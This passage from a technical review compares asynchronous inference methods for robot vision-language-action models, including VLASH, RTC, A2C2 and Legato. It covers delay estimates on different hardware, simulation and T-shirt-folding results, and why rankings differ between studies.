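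The same choice hardly affected training-time RTC on Kinetix. Agouzoul argues that this is because a model extrapolates more naturally from committed actions than from a shifted state. The way he trained the models may also explain part of the difference. For training-time RTC, he drew short delays much more often than long ones, so widening the range took few examples away from the short delays. If VLASH draws all offsets equally often, widening the range from 0 to 4 to 0 to 15 cuts each offset's share of the examples from a fifth to a sixteenth. He also trained the VLASH networks from scratch, whereas training-time RTC started from a network that had already learned the tasks without delay.

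Sampling short offsets more often during training might therefore reduce VLASH's losses, but nobody seems to have published a test of it. For now, a developer who expects a delay of two steps should probably train on offsets up to about four, and accept worse results if the robot later runs on a slower computer.

### Which delays occur in practice

To relate these delays to real equipment, Agouzoul used estimates for π0 from *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026), which analyses how fast VLAs can run on various processors and networks. He converted the estimates into steps at 50 steps a second. The last column adds the offset calculated by VLASH's rule, which rounds up instead of down.

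| Where the model runs | Time (ms) | Agouzoul's delay | VLASH offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| B100 data-centre processor, no network | 3.2 | 0 | 1 |
| B100 over Wi-Fi 7 | 8.4 | 0 | 1 |
| B100 in a fast cloud, wired | 23.4 | 1 | 2 |
| B100 over 5G | 27.8 | 1 | 2 |
| RTX 4090, no network | 31.1 | 1 | 2 |
| Jetson Thor on the robot | 52.6 | 2 | 3 |
| B100 over 4G | 73.0 | 3 | 4 |
| B100 in a slow cloud, over 4G | 273.4 | 13 | 14 |

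All but the last of these delays fall within the range of one to four steps that the VLASH team tested. But these estimates are based on the hardware's theoretical limits, and real systems are often slower. At this control rate, the 103 milliseconds that Tang and colleagues measured on their laptop would be six steps, and the 170 milliseconds that Jiang and colleagues measured over a local network would be nine. Agouzoul measured 405 milliseconds for SmolVLA on the RTX 3090, or 20 steps by his rounding, which is the longest delay in his LIBERO test.

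The VLASH team's results are relevant to robots with a fast graphics card and well-optimised software. For slower equipment or a remote server, the results for 5 to 20 steps are more relevant, and there VLASH loses more accuracy and has stronger competitors.

A slow network also limits the benefit of running the model continuously. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* estimates that overlapping computation and transmission lets a server produce 2.6 to 6 times as many chunks per second over wireless connections. But each chunk still takes as long to arrive, so the image it was computed from is just as old.

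### Folding T-shirts on a physical robot

The folding trials by Wu and colleagues tested VLASH as a user would run it, since a physical robot can't look up its future state. Two Piper arms started with a randomly crumpled T-shirt, picked it up by certain points, flattened it, laid it down and folded it three times. Six methods, all running π0.5, each had ten attempts at each of three shirts of different sizes and colours, for a total of 180 attempts.

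The table also includes two measures of smoothness for one joint of the left arm. One is peak acceleration, which comes from a single representative trial. The other is the gap, which is the average difference between the old and new chunks' commands when the robot switches chunks.

| Method | Model runs per second | Successes in 30 | 95% interval | Average time (s) | Peak acceleration (rad/s²) | Gap at a switch |
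|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legato | 2 | 29 | 83–99% | 73.6 | 47 | 0.4° |
| VLASH | 2 | 28 | 79–98% | 77.7 | 74 | 1.0° |
| Temporal smoothing | 3 | 23 | 59–88% | 93.9 | 26 | 5.7° |
| Training-time RTC | 1 | 19 | 46–78% | 129.4 | 393 | 3.6° |
| Naive asynchronous | 1 | 19 | 46–78% | 124.1 | 744 | 8.8° |
| RTC | 3 | 18 | 42–75% | 133.7 | 66 | 6.7° |

Legato and VLASH were one success apart, too small a gap to show which is more reliable. VLASH's lead over the naive method is more convincing, because if the two were equally reliable, a gap of nine or more successes would arise in only about one in 100 such comparisons. The gap of five between VLASH and temporal smoothing would arise by chance about once in seven, so VLASH may not be more reliable than temporal smoothing, which needs no training. VLASH was, however, 16 seconds faster per shirt than temporal smoothing.

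Wu and colleagues combined success and speed into successful folds per hour. Legato completed 47, VLASH 43 and the naive method 18. Their formula averages the time over all trials, but in another table they label the same averages for Legato and temporal smoothing as times for successful trials. If that label is right, the hourly figures leave out the time spent on failed trials.

The smoothness measures can also be misleading. Temporal smoothing had the lowest peak acceleration but a large gap at the switches, because it softens each jump without making the two plans match. A small gap isn't always good, because the new plan should differ from the old one when the shirt slips.

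The team ran each method with the settings that had worked best for it in preliminary tests, which is fair but makes it hard to say why one did better. Legato sent the arms 50 commands a second and generated each chunk in five steps, while the others sent 30 commands a second and used ten steps. These differences may explain the four-second gap between Legato and VLASH.

VLASH also ran the model twice as often as the naive method, so it worked from newer images. This can't fully explain its lead, because RTC and temporal smoothing ran the model even more often and did worse. The naive method probably did best at one run per second because each switch risked a jolt.

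### Why the rankings disagree

VLASH did better than every other asynchronous method in its authors' tests. It came close to first place in the folding trials but finished well behind A2C2 in most of Agouzoul's tests. The table shows how the main tests differed.

| Test | Model | Delay (steps) | Actions carried out per chunk | How VLASH did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, Kinetix | Small network | 0–4 | 1–4 | Ahead of RTC and naive |
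| Agouzoul, Kinetix | Small network | 0–15 | 1–15 | Behind A2C2 |
| Agouzoul, LIBERO | SmolVLA | 0–20 | 50 | Close behind A2C2 at 20 |
| Jiang and colleagues, LIBERO | π0.5, SmolVLA | 5–20 | 25 | Behind FutureRTC |
| Wu and colleagues, T-shirts | π0.5 | At least 2 | About 15 | Close behind Legato |

Much of the disagreement comes from which methods each test compared with VLASH. Only Agouzoul's tests included A2C2, and only the folding trials included Legato. No published test seems to compare VLASH, A2C2 and Legato on the same robot. The two methods that beat VLASH in the simulations, A2C2 and FutureRTC, both compensate for the outdated image, which VLASH uses unchanged.

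The share of an RTC chunk taken up by committed actions depends on both the chunk length and the delay. In the VLASH team's Kinetix test, with a delay of four steps and chunks of eight actions, committed actions filled half of each chunk. In the folding trials, one run of the model took about two steps and chunks had 50 actions, so committed actions filled only a small part of each chunk and can't explain RTC's poor results there.

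The naive baseline's results also vary between tests. With SmolVLA on LIBERO and a delay of 20 steps, it succeeded in 56 per cent of attempts in Jiang and colleagues' test but only 10 to 12 per cent in Agouzoul's. Jiang and colleagues discarded the outdated actions at the start of each chunk. A robot that carries out all 50 actions of a 50-action chunk cannot discard any, so Agouzoul's may have started each chunk from its first action and repeated movements it had already made. VLASH improves most on such a baseline because it corrects this error.

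Results also depend on how sensitive the task is to delay. Wen and colleagues tested π0.5 without VLASH at delays of 50 and 200 milliseconds. Under the lazy schedule, asynchronous inference recovered much of the success lost under synchronous inference, even though its images were equally old on average, so most of that recovery came from removing the pauses. Grasping and setting down objects depended more on recent images. At 200 milliseconds, no schedule reliably restored the success rate that π0.5 had without delay. On tasks that depend less on recent images, any method that keeps the robot moving will score well, and methods will differ little.

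The results may also depend on who set up each method. Tang and colleagues knew their own method best. Jiang and colleagues had the official VLASH code for LIBERO but rebuilt the other training-based methods themselves. Training-time RTC did no better than naive inference in the folding trials, although it was clearly better in Agouzoul's Kinetix tests. Wu and colleagues traced jolts like those from training-time RTC to a mismatch between the assumed and real delay, which a different set-up might have avoided.

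Scores for VLASH itself also vary widely. Jiang and colleagues and Qu and colleagues report LIBERO results for π0.5 that differ by 35 points at a delay of five steps. They used different chunk lengths, but that hardly seems enough to explain the gap. Differences between set-ups can evidently be larger than differences between the methods being tested.

*DelayOPSD* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, November 2026) points to a further cause in the training data. It compared the actions that a model plans from an old image with those it plans from the image at the switch. The two plans hardly differed on recordings of people doing the task, but they differed a great deal during the model's own attempts under delay, especially failed ones. Once a delayed robot has drifted off course, it needs corrections that the recordings rarely contain.

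Their method therefore records the model's own delayed attempts, including failures. A copy of the model uses the image from the moment of the switch to work out what the robot should do. The delayed model, which has only the old image and the committed actions, learns to match the copy's output. With SmolVLA on LIBERO and a delay of ten steps, this gave a success rate of 78.7 per cent, compared with 70.4 per cent for the naive method and 70.2 per cent for training on human recordings.

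Offset training also relies entirely on human recordings, so VLASH may have the same weakness. But Kim and colleagues' recording-trained model received the committed actions rather than a later state, so the result doesn't directly apply to VLASH. On a physical arm with a delay of 15 steps, their method raised success from 46 to 62 per cent. The method doesn't rule out supplying a predicted state as well, and a natural next experiment would be to train a VLASH model on its own delayed attempts.
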